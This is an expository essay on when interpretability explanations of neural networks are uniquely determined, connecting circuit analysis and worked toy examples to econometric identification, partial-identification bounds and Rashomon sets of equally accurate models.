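# When Interpretability Explanations Are Identifiable, and What Follows When They Are Not

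## What would make an explanation of a model unique?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained model arrives at its outputs. The models are mostly neural networks, large systems of arithmetic whose settings come from an automatic training process. Engineers choose the training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns and usually do not know what it has learned. An explanation is a simplified, human-readable description of how a model produces some behaviour. It can be a list of the inputs that mattered, a diagram of the parts involved, or a short algorithm.

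Researchers can now produce such descriptions for many behaviours, but it is less clear how often the same evidence would support a different description equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited evidence of a stated kind, together with stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the term to explanations of neural networks and noted that the field seems to tacitly assume that explanations are unique.

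### Networks, activations and interventions

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph, or a series of vectors representing a sentence, one for each word or fragment of a word. The network contains layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data.

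Most language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

where h_0 is the encoded input. Attn_k is the contribution of layer k's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP_k is the contribution of its multilayer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can look at what one part added, or take it away.

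A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a given input. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers can record every activation, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, but a recording only shows which information is present, and a network may carry information it never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of language models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require.

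To find out what the network does use, researchers intervene by setting an internal value, letting the rest of the computation run, and looking at the output. Ablation removes a part's contribution, typically by replacing it with zero or an average value. Activation patching replaces it with the part's value on another input. The part's measured effect is the model's score in the normal run minus its score in the altered run. Interventions give stronger evidence than recordings, but Hu and colleagues note that a single effect can fit several accounts of what a part does, and that later parts of the network can partly compensate for ablated attention heads.

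### Four kinds of explanation

Input attributions, the simplest kind of explanation, score each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. For example, a saliency map uses the gradient of the output to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. Attributions show which inputs mattered, but not how the model used them to produce the output. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction.

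Features describe what the activations stand for. Many individual units, or neurons, respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers often look for directions in the space of activations (fixed combinations of many neurons). They look for a direction that tracks one concept, where shifting the activations along it changes the matching behaviour. For example, shifting them along one such direction makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues warn that finding this direction does not rule out other representations of refusal in the network.

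A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a behaviour. The standard small example is a circuit that completes repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. One attention head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position holding C records that B came before. A second head, working at the final B, attends to the position with that record, which holds C. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually leave it intact, replace the signals from everything outside it, and check how closely the output matches that of the full model. They call this match faithfulness.

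The most ambitious kind of explanation is an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a vision model that recognises rectangles, in which some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last component checks that there are four right angles. Such an explanation consists of the algorithm (the "what") and a mapping from its steps to particular activations (the "where"). Researchers can test it by changing a step in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, then comparing the outputs.

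Two different kinds of explanation, such as a list of important words and a circuit diagram, can both be right about the same prediction. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and way of simplifying but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Questions, allowed explanations and error

Whether the evidence leaves one explanation standing depends on what counts as evidence and what counts as an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Maxime Méloux and co-authors, makes both explicit. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found responses to social emotions in a dead fish.) The paper defines an interpretability task by three choices. The first is μ, a distribution over questions about the network, such as what it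 outputs on ordinary inputs, or what it would output with a certain activation held at 0. Then comes E, the set of allowed explanations, for example all circuits. Last is D, a measure of how far an explanation's answer lies from the network's own. The error of an explanation e is the average

L(e) = E_q[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ], with questions q drawn from μ.

The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the researcher declared harmless in advance. A typical such difference is a rotation of the coordinate axes used to describe the activations.

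Existing methods fit this scheme. In circuit discovery, E contains the subgraphs of the network, the questions concern outputs after ablating everything outside the candidate subgraph, and D is a distance between output distributions. In input attribution, E contains sets of additive scores, and the questions concern how the output changes near one input.

An explanation can be the unique best one in E and still be poor, if nothing in E describes the network well. When two explanations tie, collecting more data of the same sort will not break the tie, because L(e) already averages over the whole distribution of questions.

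The three choices also affect which explanation ranks highest. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that pick out the words behind a text classifier's prediction. One accepted test keeps only those words and checks that the prediction holds, while another deletes them and checks that it weakens. They prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. "The most faithful explanation" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which questions the explanation has to answer.

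### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons* includes an example small enough to work through by hand. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output is Y = A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1. The network therefore outputs X, and either node alone would be enough to produce that output.

The allowed explanations are the four circuits formed from the internal nodes: {A}, {B}, {A,B} and the empty circuit. A circuit's output is what the network produces when every node outside the circuit is set to 0. Intervening on a node outside the circuit doesn't change this output, since that node stays at 0. The error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the network's. Suppose X = 1 half the time.

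If the only question is what the network outputs on ordinary inputs, three circuits tie with an error of 0, so the task is not identifiable. Circuit {A} sets B to 0 and outputs A OR 0, which is X, so its error is 0. Circuit {B} has error 0 for the same reason, and circuit {A,B} has error 0 because it removes nothing. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1, so its error is 0.5.

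Choosing the smallest circuit that works rules out {A,B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Any other rule that treats the two nodes alike will also score them equally, because exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged. A researcher could count {A} and {B} as the same explanation, and the smallest-circuit rule would then return one answer, "a single copy of the input". But that answer omits the backup copy, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to switch the behaviour off.

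The better remedy is to ask more. Add four interventions, setting A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 and B to 1, and give all five questions equal weight. The paper proves that {A,B} then has the least error by showing that the errors of {A} and {B} are above zero. The exact figures follow from its definitions:

| Question | Network's output | Error of {A} | Error of {B} | Error of {A,B} | Error of empty circuit |
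| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

In the column for {A}, two of the five questions produce errors. With A set to 0, the full network still outputs X through B, but the circuit outputs 0, so they differ when X is 1. With B set to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit still outputs X, so they differ when X is 0. The average error is therefore (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.2. The column for {B} is the same with A and B swapped. For the empty circuit, the average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.7. Only {A,B} has no error, so the enlarged task is identifiable.

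The rows also show that setting either A or B alone to 0 leaves the network's output unchanged. Somebody who ablated one node at a time and looked only at the output would conclude that neither node does anything. In the usual terms, {A} and {B} are each sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary.

The choice of which interventions to add also matters. Each of the four rules out only one of the two small circuits, so no single one is enough. The two interventions on A are enough together, because setting A to 0 rules out {A} and setting A to 1 rules out {B}. But setting A to 0 and setting B to 1 both rule out {A}, so that pair leaves {B} tied with {A,B}.

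The original tie depends on the rule that ablated nodes become 0. If they became 1 instead, circuit {A} would output 1 on every input, and the ordinary question alone would single out {A,B}. For a network that computes A AND B, 1 produces the tie and 0 breaks it. The choice of replacement also matters in real language models. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally sized circuits for a task in which the model must complete a year with a later one. In 4.4% of pairs with replacement signals from other prompts, and 53.4% with zeros, the faithfulness score favoured the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. They judged behaviour with signals from other prompts in both cases, which probably makes the other-prompts rule look better, but the gap is large.

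### Adding questions

The example illustrates a general result in the same paper. Suppose some allowed explanation is exact, meaning that it answers every question correctly. Then adding questions can only shrink the set of exact explanations or leave it unchanged, because an explanation that answers a whole list of questions correctly also answers any part of that list correctly. A researcher therefore cannot make an explanation unique by asking fewer questions.

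The result depends on the condition about exactness. Suppose {A,B} is not an allowed circuit and we ask only what happens when A is set to 0. Circuit {B} is exact and is the unique best explanation. If we also ask what happens when A is set to 1, {B} errs on the new question, {A} errs on the old one, and both have an average error of 0.25. The extra question turns a unique answer into a tie because no remaining circuit is exact on both questions. Explanations of large networks are rarely exact. Barez and colleagues say a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it targets, so the result for exact explanations is more a guide to practice than a guarantee.

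Researchers can also shrink the set by allowing fewer explanations, which is legitimate if they report the restriction as an assumption and not as a finding. The paper recommends richer interventions for redundant pathways, with the caveat that in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the pathways. In the toy network, the right interventions were obvious because the wiring was already known.

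### What depends on uniqueness

People use explanations to make decisions. Shanklin and colleagues mention clinicians checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, developers looking for the cause of an error, and US lenders, who must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. If several incompatible explanations fit equally well, the one these people get depends partly on incidental choices such as the dataset or the search settings. The explanations give the same answers to the questions already asked but may give different answers for new inputs, which is where users need them. Common practice does little to reveal this problem. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), audits under European data-protection law typically report the attribution scores of one selected model, without checking whether another accurate model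 would have led to a different explanation of the decision.

A true explanation can still mislead someone who acts on it. US public housing rules bar families whose assets exceed a limit and, separately, families that own a suitable home. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave a language model these rules and an application that failed on both counts. The model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high, but the denial has the same form as A OR B, and the explanation named only A. A family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

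This was common in the seven rule systems Arunkumar studied, which covered benefits and computer access. In six of them, among denials with at least two independent reasons, fixing any single correct reason would have left the person denied 95 to 100% of the time. These are shares of all possible applications under the rules, not of real applicants. Arunkumar could calculate them exactly because the rules were written down, but a developer who wants to remove a behaviour from a neural network has no such rules to consult. If the circuit analysis returned {A}, the developer will disable A, and the network will go on producing the same output through B.

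## How does econometrics decide what data can settle?

Economists ran into this problem about a century ago. They often want to know something that no record shows directly, such as how buyers would react to a new tax, and must infer it from what people did under the old rules. But quite different accounts of a market can imply exactly the same records. Econometrics, the branch of economics that draws conclusions from data, developed concepts for deciding when this happens and what a researcher can still learn. Most of these concepts also apply to explanations of neural networks.

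### What unlimited data would reveal

Econometricians ask whether data could determine a quantity before they estimate it from a finite sample. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) starts with everything a researcher could learn from unlimited data of the type at hand. For a survey of randomly chosen households, that is the full joint distribution of the answers. Lewbel then asks whether this knowledge, together with the assumptions, determines the quantity of interest.

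The order matters because more data can make an estimate more precise but, as with tied explanations, cannot separate two values that imply the same data. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) separated these two problems by supposing that the researcher already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, then asking what would still be unknown.

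"Unlimited" refers to the amount of data, not its kind. In one of Lewbel's examples, an experimenter chooses a temperature and records the outcome. They learn about outcomes only at temperatures the equipment can reach, however many times they repeat the experiment.

### Supply and demand

The standard example concerns a market. Suppose a researcher records the price p and the quantity sold q of some crop every year, and that buyers and sellers in fact behave like this (the numbers are invented):

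demand: q = 10 − 2p + u

supply: q = 1 + p + v

Here u and v are unrecorded random shifts that average zero. The average price is 3 and the average quantity is 4.

Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows both equations and mixes them. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives q = 7 − p plus a random shift, which the prankster presents as demand. One sixth of demand plus five sixths of supply gives q = 2.5 + 0.5p plus a random shift, which the prankster presents as supply. Every year's price and quantity satisfy the true equations, so they satisfy the mixtures too. The fake demand curve slopes down and the fake supply curve slopes up, as they should. A researcher can't detect the fraud from any number of records without knowing something more about the random shifts, for example that u and v are independent.

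The true and fake equations agree on all the existing data but predict different effects when somebody intervenes in the market. If the government takes 1.5 from sellers for every unit sold, the true equations imply that the average quantity falls from 4 to 3, while the fake ones imply that it falls only to 3.5.

Koopmans's remedy is a variable that belongs in only one of the equations. Suppose rainfall affects how much farmers supply but does not directly affect how much buyers want. Any mixture of the two equations now contains rainfall, so it can't be mistaken for the demand equation. If a unit of rain adds 1 to the right-hand side of the supply equation, it lowers the price by 1/3 and raises the quantity by 2/3. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −2, the true slope of demand. The supply equation remains unidentified, since a mixture containing rainfall has the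 same form. If rain has no effect on supply, demand is unidentified too.

To identify the demand curve from rainfall records, the researcher also had to assume that rain does not affect demand. The researcher cannot test this assumption with only one such variable. With a second, such as the price of fertiliser, the researcher could compute the demand slope once from each variable, and a disagreement would show that at least one assumption is wrong. Economists call the slope overidentified when it can be computed in more than one way like this.

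### Structures and observational equivalence

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, turned examples like this into general definitions. A structure is one complete account of how the data arise. It consists of specific equations and a specific probability distribution for the unobserved variables, and it generates exactly one distribution H of the observed variables y. A model is the set of structures that the researcher is willing to consider. (This is a different use of "model" from the one in machine learning, where it means a single trained system.) Two structures S and S* are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution:

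H(y | S) = H(y | S*) for all y

A structure is identified if no other structure in the model is equivalent to it. In the model without rainfall, the prankster's equations are equivalent to the true ones, so neither curve is identified.

A researcher may care about only one quantity, θ. It is identified if every structure equivalent to the true one gives θ the same value. Lewbel calls this point identification, to distinguish it from cases where the evidence narrows θ to several values. Since nobody knows beforehand which structure is true, a proof of identification normally has to cover every structure in the model.

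Under these definitions, a researcher can always cheat to obtain identification, by removing structures from the model until one is left. Koopmans and Reiersol warned against this, writing that researchers should choose a model based on prior knowledge, and possibly simplicity, but never because it makes an interesting quantity identifiable.

### Learning a combination without learning its parts

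A quantity can be identified even when the unknowns it depends on are not. Suppose a researcher wants to explain y by two inputs, using the equation y = b1·x1 + b2·x2. In all the data, x2 happens to equal 2 times x1, and y equals 6 times x1. Substituting 2·x1 for x2 gives

y = (b1 + 2·b2)·x1, so b1 + 2·b2 = 6

The coefficient pairs (6, 0), (0, 3), (2, 2) and (10, −2) all satisfy b1 + 2·b2 = 6, as does every other pair on that line. The data therefore cannot show whether x2 affects y or, if it does, in which direction. But the combination b1 + 2·b2 is identified, because it equals 6 for every pair.

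The encyclopedia article *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) gives the general rule for which combinations the data can determine. In this example, they are only the multiples of b1 + 2·b2. The sum b1 + b2 is not one of them, since it equals 6, 3 and 4 for the three pairs above.

How useful the result is depends on the inputs a user will meet. For x1 = 5 and x2 = 10, which follow the old pattern, all the pairs predict y = 30. If somebody breaks the pattern by setting x2 to 0 while x1 stays at 5, the three pairs predict 30, 0 and 10. More data that follow the old pattern would not show which pair is correct, but a single accurate observation with x2 different from 2·x1 would, provided the equation is right.

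Software can hide the problem because many programs break such ties by returning the solution whose values have the smallest sum of squares, which here is (1.2, 2.4). The program will return this answer every time, but the answer is unique only because of the tie-breaking rule. Dufour and Hsiao note that different ways of solving the equations correspond to different identifying restrictions. An attribution method that divides credit between two inputs that always move together has the same problem.

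Koopmans gave a similar example for markets. If demand depends on both this year's and last year's income, and supply on neither, the data can determine the relative importance of the two incomes but not the effect of price on demand. So after finding many equivalent descriptions, it is usually worth asking which questions have the same answer under all of them.

### Differences that are only labels

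Sometimes two models fit the data equally well because they differ only in how they are written. Suppose the probability that a customer buys a product is g(2·x1 + 4·x2), where g is an unknown increasing function. If we halve both weights and replace g with a function that doubles its input before applying g, every probability stays the same. The data can therefore determine the ratio of the weights but not their size. A researcher can set the first weight to 1 without changing any probability, a choice economists call a normalisation.

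Lewbel counts a choice as a normalisation if it leaves the meaningful quantities unchanged, so whether it qualifies depends on what people will use the answer for. In a survey that asks people whether they would pay a stated price, the weighted sum can represent the dollars a person is willing to pay. The prices in the survey supply the correct scale, and halving the weights would halve the estimated value of the product. Setting b2 to 0 in the earlier example also fails the test for anyone who may change x2 on its own. The earlier rotation of activation axes passes only as long as nobody attaches a meaning to the individual axes.

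### Local and weak identification

Identification can also be only local. A value is locally identified if no other value close to it is observationally equivalent, although a distant one may be. If the data show only that θ² = 9, then θ is 3 or −3, and knowing its sign would be enough to choose between them. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, showed that under weak regularity conditions the unknowns are locally identified exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix measures how strongly the distribution of the data responds to small changes in the unknowns. In a regression with x2 = 2·x1, it is singular because raising b1 by 2 and lowering b2 by 1 leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

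Weak identification means that the data determine the quantity, but so weakly that the usual estimates and margins of error are unreliable. Dufour and Hsiao describe a study of how schooling affects earnings that relied on instruments, variables used as rainfall was above. When other economists re-examined it with 329,000 observations and replaced the instruments with random numbers, they got very similar estimates and standard errors. The original instruments evidently carried little information about schooling, which neither the sample size nor the reported precision had revealed.

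### Bounds in place of a single answer

For most of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as all or nothing. If credible assumptions did not identify a quantity, they added stronger ones until it was identified. From the late 1980s onwards, the economist Charles Manski developed an alternative in which researchers report every value compatible with the data and the assumptions. These values form the identified set.

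Missing data provide the simplest case. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, retells Manski's original example, a study of whether homeless people have a home six months later, in which the interviewers can find only some of them again. Suppose they find 80%, and 60% of those now have a home. The people they found contribute 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the overall rate. The other 20% contribute nothing if none of them has a home, and 0.20 if all of them do. The overall rate therefore lies between 48% and 68%, whatever happened to the people who disappeared. In general, if a share m is missing and a fraction r of the observed cases are positive,

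(1 − m)·r ≤ overall rate ≤ (1 − m)·r + m

The width of the interval is m, the share missing, so interviewing ten times as many people does not narrow it if a fifth of them are still missing.

An assumption about the missing people does narrow it:

| Assumption about the missing 20% | Their rate | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0–100% | 48–68% |
| They do no better than the people found | 0–60% | 48–60% |
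| Their rate is within 10 points of the others' | 50–70% | 58–62% |
| Their rate is the same | 60% | 60% |

Researchers usually assume the last row, which is called "missing at random". This assumption reduces the interval to a single value, but nothing in the data supports it over the other rows. It could be wrong, because people who are still homeless may well be harder to find.

Assumptions can also connect several sources of data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers three clinicians whose records put their patients' survival probability in the intervals [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest interval, [0.4, 0.7], adds nothing, because the other two already give this range. Data can also refute such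 an assumption. If any two of the intervals had not overlapped, the probability could not have been the same for all three groups.

Bounds are not always informative. If incomes have no upper limit, and even 1% of them are missing, the average has no upper bound because the missing incomes could be arbitrarily large. But by the formulas in Molinari's chapter, the median must lie between roughly the 49.5th and 50.5th percentiles of the observed incomes. The exact quantity a claim is about, which economists call the estimand, can therefore matter as much as the amount of evidence.

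### The price of stronger assumptions

Manski summarises the trade-off in a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", by which conclusions become less believable as a researcher assumes more. This follows logically when one assumption implies another. Anyone who accepts the assumption in the last row of the table must also accept the one in the row above it, but not the other way round, so the last assumption cannot be the more probable of the two. The law does not establish how credible any particular assumption is. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, adds that better data, or better knowledge of how the data arose, can ease the trade-off.

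Manski also doubts the common habit of picking the simplest hypothesis that fits, and says he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Koopmans and Reiersol, however, allowed simplicity as a possible ground for choosing a model. The disagreement matters for interpretability because researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works.

Many economists dislike bounds. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose worst-case bounds for missing survey answers in the 1950s, later judged them too wide to be useful. Lewbel reports that applied researchers still seldom use identified sets, mainly because the statistical methods are complicated. These are fair complaints about convenience, but a wide interval is still the correct answer if narrowing it would require an assumption nobody can defend.

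Sampling error widens the bounds. With 1,000 people in the homelessness study, adding the usual 95% margins to the two ends gives a range of about 45% to 71%. With 100,000 people, it is about 47.7% to 68.3%. As the sample grows, this confidence region shrinks towards the identified set, so it never becomes a point. A researcher who assumes that the data are missing at random would instead report 56.6% to 63.4% for the smaller sample and 59.7% to 60.3% for the larger one. If in fact none of the missing people has a home, the true rate is 48%. Both of the researcher's intervals miss it, and the larger sample only gives a narrower interval around the wrong value.

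### How far the analogy with interpretability goes

Identification can be defined without a sample, or even probabilities. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines it using a set of possible objects and two maps. One map takes each object to what the researcher observes, and the other to what the researcher wants to know. The quantity of interest is identifiable if any two objects that produce the same observation also have the same value of that quantity.

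This fits a neural network well when someone can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The possible objects are all the networks that could produce those outputs, and a network with one copy of a mechanism may behave exactly like a network with two. The tester is in much the same position as an economist looking at prices and quantities.

A researcher who has a network's weights is much better off than an economist, who cannot observe the demand curve directly or rerun last year with a different tax. The researcher can read every weight and run the same input again with one part of the network altered. In Basse and Bojinov's terms, the researcher observes the whole object, so every precisely defined property of it is identifiable. For example, the researcher can compute the effect of setting one attention head to zero on a given input. There are too many possible interventions to run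 them all, but that is a limit of time and computing power, not of identifiability.

Explanations can still fit equally well, as they did in the two-pathway network, whose wiring was completely known. The open question is which simpler description of a fully known system is right, and here the analogy with econometrics is weaker. Koopmans assumed that one structure in the model was true and had produced the data. In interpretability, the network itself produced the outputs, and the candidate circuits or algorithms are usually simplifications of it. Two of them may be equally good even when every fact about the network is known.

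Economics partly shares this difficulty. Dufour and Hsiao point out that almost all econometric models are approximations, and conclude that identification is a property of the model and not necessarily of the real world. But buyers respond to a tax in some definite way, whichever model an economist prefers. It is much less clear that a network has one correct three-step summary before anyone specifies what the summary must get right.

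The list of allowed descriptions and the choice of tests therefore narrow the candidate explanations, as assumptions about the origin of the data do in economics. Limiting the size of a circuit removes candidates, just as keeping rainfall out of the demand equation did. But excluding rainfall rests on a factual claim that buyers ignore the rain, while a size limit is partly a decision about how much a person can read. A researcher can reasonably prefer a small circuit for that reason, but needs a separate argument to conclude that the network relies on nothing else.

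## What can be learned when many models are equally accurate?

Observationally equivalent descriptions fit the data equally well. Trained models rarely match each other's accuracy exactly, but they often come close, and models with nearly the same accuracy can use their inputs very differently. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

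Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give an example with loans. They trained several kinds of model to predict who will default, using 23 facts about each person's credit history. Then they scrambled one input at a time and measured how much the error grew:

| Kind of model | Test accuracy | External risk score | Recent credit enquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
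| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

In the last three columns, 1.18 means that the error rose by 18%. The accuracies differ by at most 1.5 percentage points, which is less than they vary between test samples. But an analyst who trained only boosted trees would conclude that the external risk score matters most, while one who trained only logistic regression would pick the share of credit in use.

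### Rashomon sets and model reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed studying all the good models together. The researcher chooses a class of models F, a measure of error, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is then

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f_ref) + ε }

where the error is an average over the whole population. The reference model can be the best one available, or a rule that people already use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging how severe an injury is.

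To measure how much a model f relies on a variable, they replace each case's value of it with the value from another random case and leave everything else alone. The variable keeps its usual spread but no longer carries any information about the outcome. Model reliance is the ratio

MR(f) = error of f with the variable scrambled / ordinary error of f

Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest model reliance in the Rashomon set. If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies heavily on the variable. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it.

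### Two correlated inputs

Suppose x1 and x2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The outcome y is x1 plus random noise of variance 1. The class contains all models of the form b1·x1 + b2·x2, and the error is the average squared difference from y, which works out as

error = 1 + (1 − b1)² + b2² − 1.8·(1 − b1)·b2

The best model is simply x1, with an error of 1.00, all of it from the noise. A model that ignores x1 has b1 = 0 and does best with b2 = 0.9, because x2 is a good substitute for x1. Its error is 1 + 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 1.19. With a tolerance of 0.20, both models are in the Rashomon set:

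| Model | Error | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5·x1 + 0.45·x2 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.9·x2 | 1.19 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 1.20 | 7.3 | 2.5 |

Reliance on x1 ranges from 1.0, meaning none, to 7.3. The model with the highest reliance gives x1 twice the weight it should have and subtracts x2 to cancel the excess. This works well as long as x1 and x2 move together. Scrambling x1 breaks the connection between them, and the error rises from 1.20 to 8.80.

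A common alternative is to drop a variable, retrain, and see how much worse the new model is. Here, dropping x1 gives a ratio of only 1.19, even though the best model's reliance on x1 is 3.0. The figures differ because the retrained model can use x2 instead, so the ratio compares two models and does not describe how either works.

Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of reliance, which scrambles x1 only among cases with the same x2. This measures how much a model uses the information that x1 has and x2 lacks. If the variables are normally distributed, conditional reliance on x1 is 1.4 for the best model and ranges from 1.0 to 1.6 over the set. So most of the original range came from information that the two inputs share.

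### Near ties, exact ties and a single fixed model

The data in this example can still show whether x1 matters. Unlimited data would show that b1 is 1 and b2 is 0. Even 1,000 new observations would usually be enough to tell x1 from 0.9·x2, since the gap of 0.19 would be more than six standard errors for normally distributed variables. The worse model is in the Rashomon set only because the researcher chose to accept an extra error of up to 0.20. With a tolerance of 0.10, no model that ignores x1 would qualify, and reliance on x1 would range from 1.2 to 6.1. With a tolerance of zero, only the best model would remain.

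An identified set has no such tolerance. If the correlation were exactly 1, as in the earlier regression where x2 was always 2·x1, the identified set would contain both models, x1 and x2, however large the sample.

Rashomon sets and identified sets can both contain many models, but someone explaining a trained network has only one. Suppose the deployed model is 2·x1 − x2. Its reliance on x1 is 7.3, and the existence of other good models doesn't make this figure uncertain. People can still describe the model in different ways. For example, its conditional reliance on x1 is 1.6, which correctly answers a different question. Real ties between explanations are also possible, as with {A} and {B} in the two-pathway network. Retraining the network or collecting more training data wouldn't break such a tie, because neither changes the model being explained.

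A large Rashomon set is therefore not evidence that any one model in it has several equally good explanations. Even a perfectly clear explanation of one model does not show that the task has to be done the way that model does it.

### Bounding a model that nobody can inspect

If a researcher can run a model, measuring its reliance on a variable directly is better than computing a range. The range is useful when the model is secret. Fisher and colleagues used it to study how much COMPAS scores depend on race and sex. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that scores defendants for US courts on how likely they are to reoffend.

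They used public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and trained models to predict each person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the person reoffended. They used 500 records to set up a flexible class of models and a reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. They set the tolerance at 10% of the error estimated on those 500 records. They called age, number of prior offences, and whether the current charge was a felony "admissible" inputs, and race and sex "inadmissible" ones.

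| Inputs | Reliance of the reference model | Range over the Rashomon set | 95% confidence interval for the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00–1.56 | 1.00–1.73 |
| Age, priors, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77–3.61 | 1.62–3.96 |

So in any model of this class that predicts the scores about as well as the reference model, scrambling race and sex raises the error by at most 56%. The paper concludes that race and sex play at most a modest role in the scores, and a smaller role than the admissible inputs do. The two ranges in the table do not overlap, but their confidence intervals overlap slightly.

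To apply this to COMPAS itself, the researchers had to assume that at least one good model in their class relies on each group of inputs as much as COMPAS does. This is weaker than assuming they had the right formula for COMPAS, but nobody outside the company can check it. They also tested the method on simulated data, using straight-line models for a curved relationship. The intervals worked when the curvature was moderate and failed when it was stronger. Larger samples generally made the failures worse.

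The labels also limit the conclusion. The study counts the number of prior offences as admissible, but that number can partly stand in for race because police arrest some groups more often than others for the same conduct. Race could therefore affect the scores through a person's record even if the figure for race and sex is low.

### Variable importance clouds

A separate range for each variable doesn't show which combinations are possible. In the worked example, some good models ignore x1 and others ignore x2, so the ranges alone don't show whether a good model could ignore both. None can, because a model that ignored both would have an error of 2.00.

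Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, compute how much each model in the Rashomon set relies on each variable. A model's reliances are the coordinates of a point, and the points together form the cloud. They plot the cloud two variables at a time to make it readable. A downward slope in a plot means that good models that rely less on one variable tend to rely more on the other.

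They prove that for linear models with uncorrelated inputs, the cloud is an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the variables. Reliance here is the increase in error, not a ratio, so 0 means no reliance. If x1 and x2 in the example were uncorrelated, reliance on x1 would lie between 1.1 and 2.9 for every model within the tolerance of 0.20, so none of these models could ignore x1. With a correlation of 0.9, reliance on x1 lies between about 0 and 7.6, so a model within the same tolerance can ignore it.

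### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

Both methods take the dataset as given, but a slightly different sample can produce a very different Rashomon set. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* with 124 simulated observations. They made 500 new datasets by drawing observations at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and found the set of good decision trees for each one. The sets ranged in size from ten trees to more than ten thousand. On a scale where 0 means unimportant, one variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one dataset and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst could therefore judge the same variable dispensable or essential, depending on the dataset.

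Their remedy is to average over the resampled datasets. For variable j and any level k,

RID_j(k) = average, over resampled datasets, of the share of models in the Rashomon set whose importance for j is at most k

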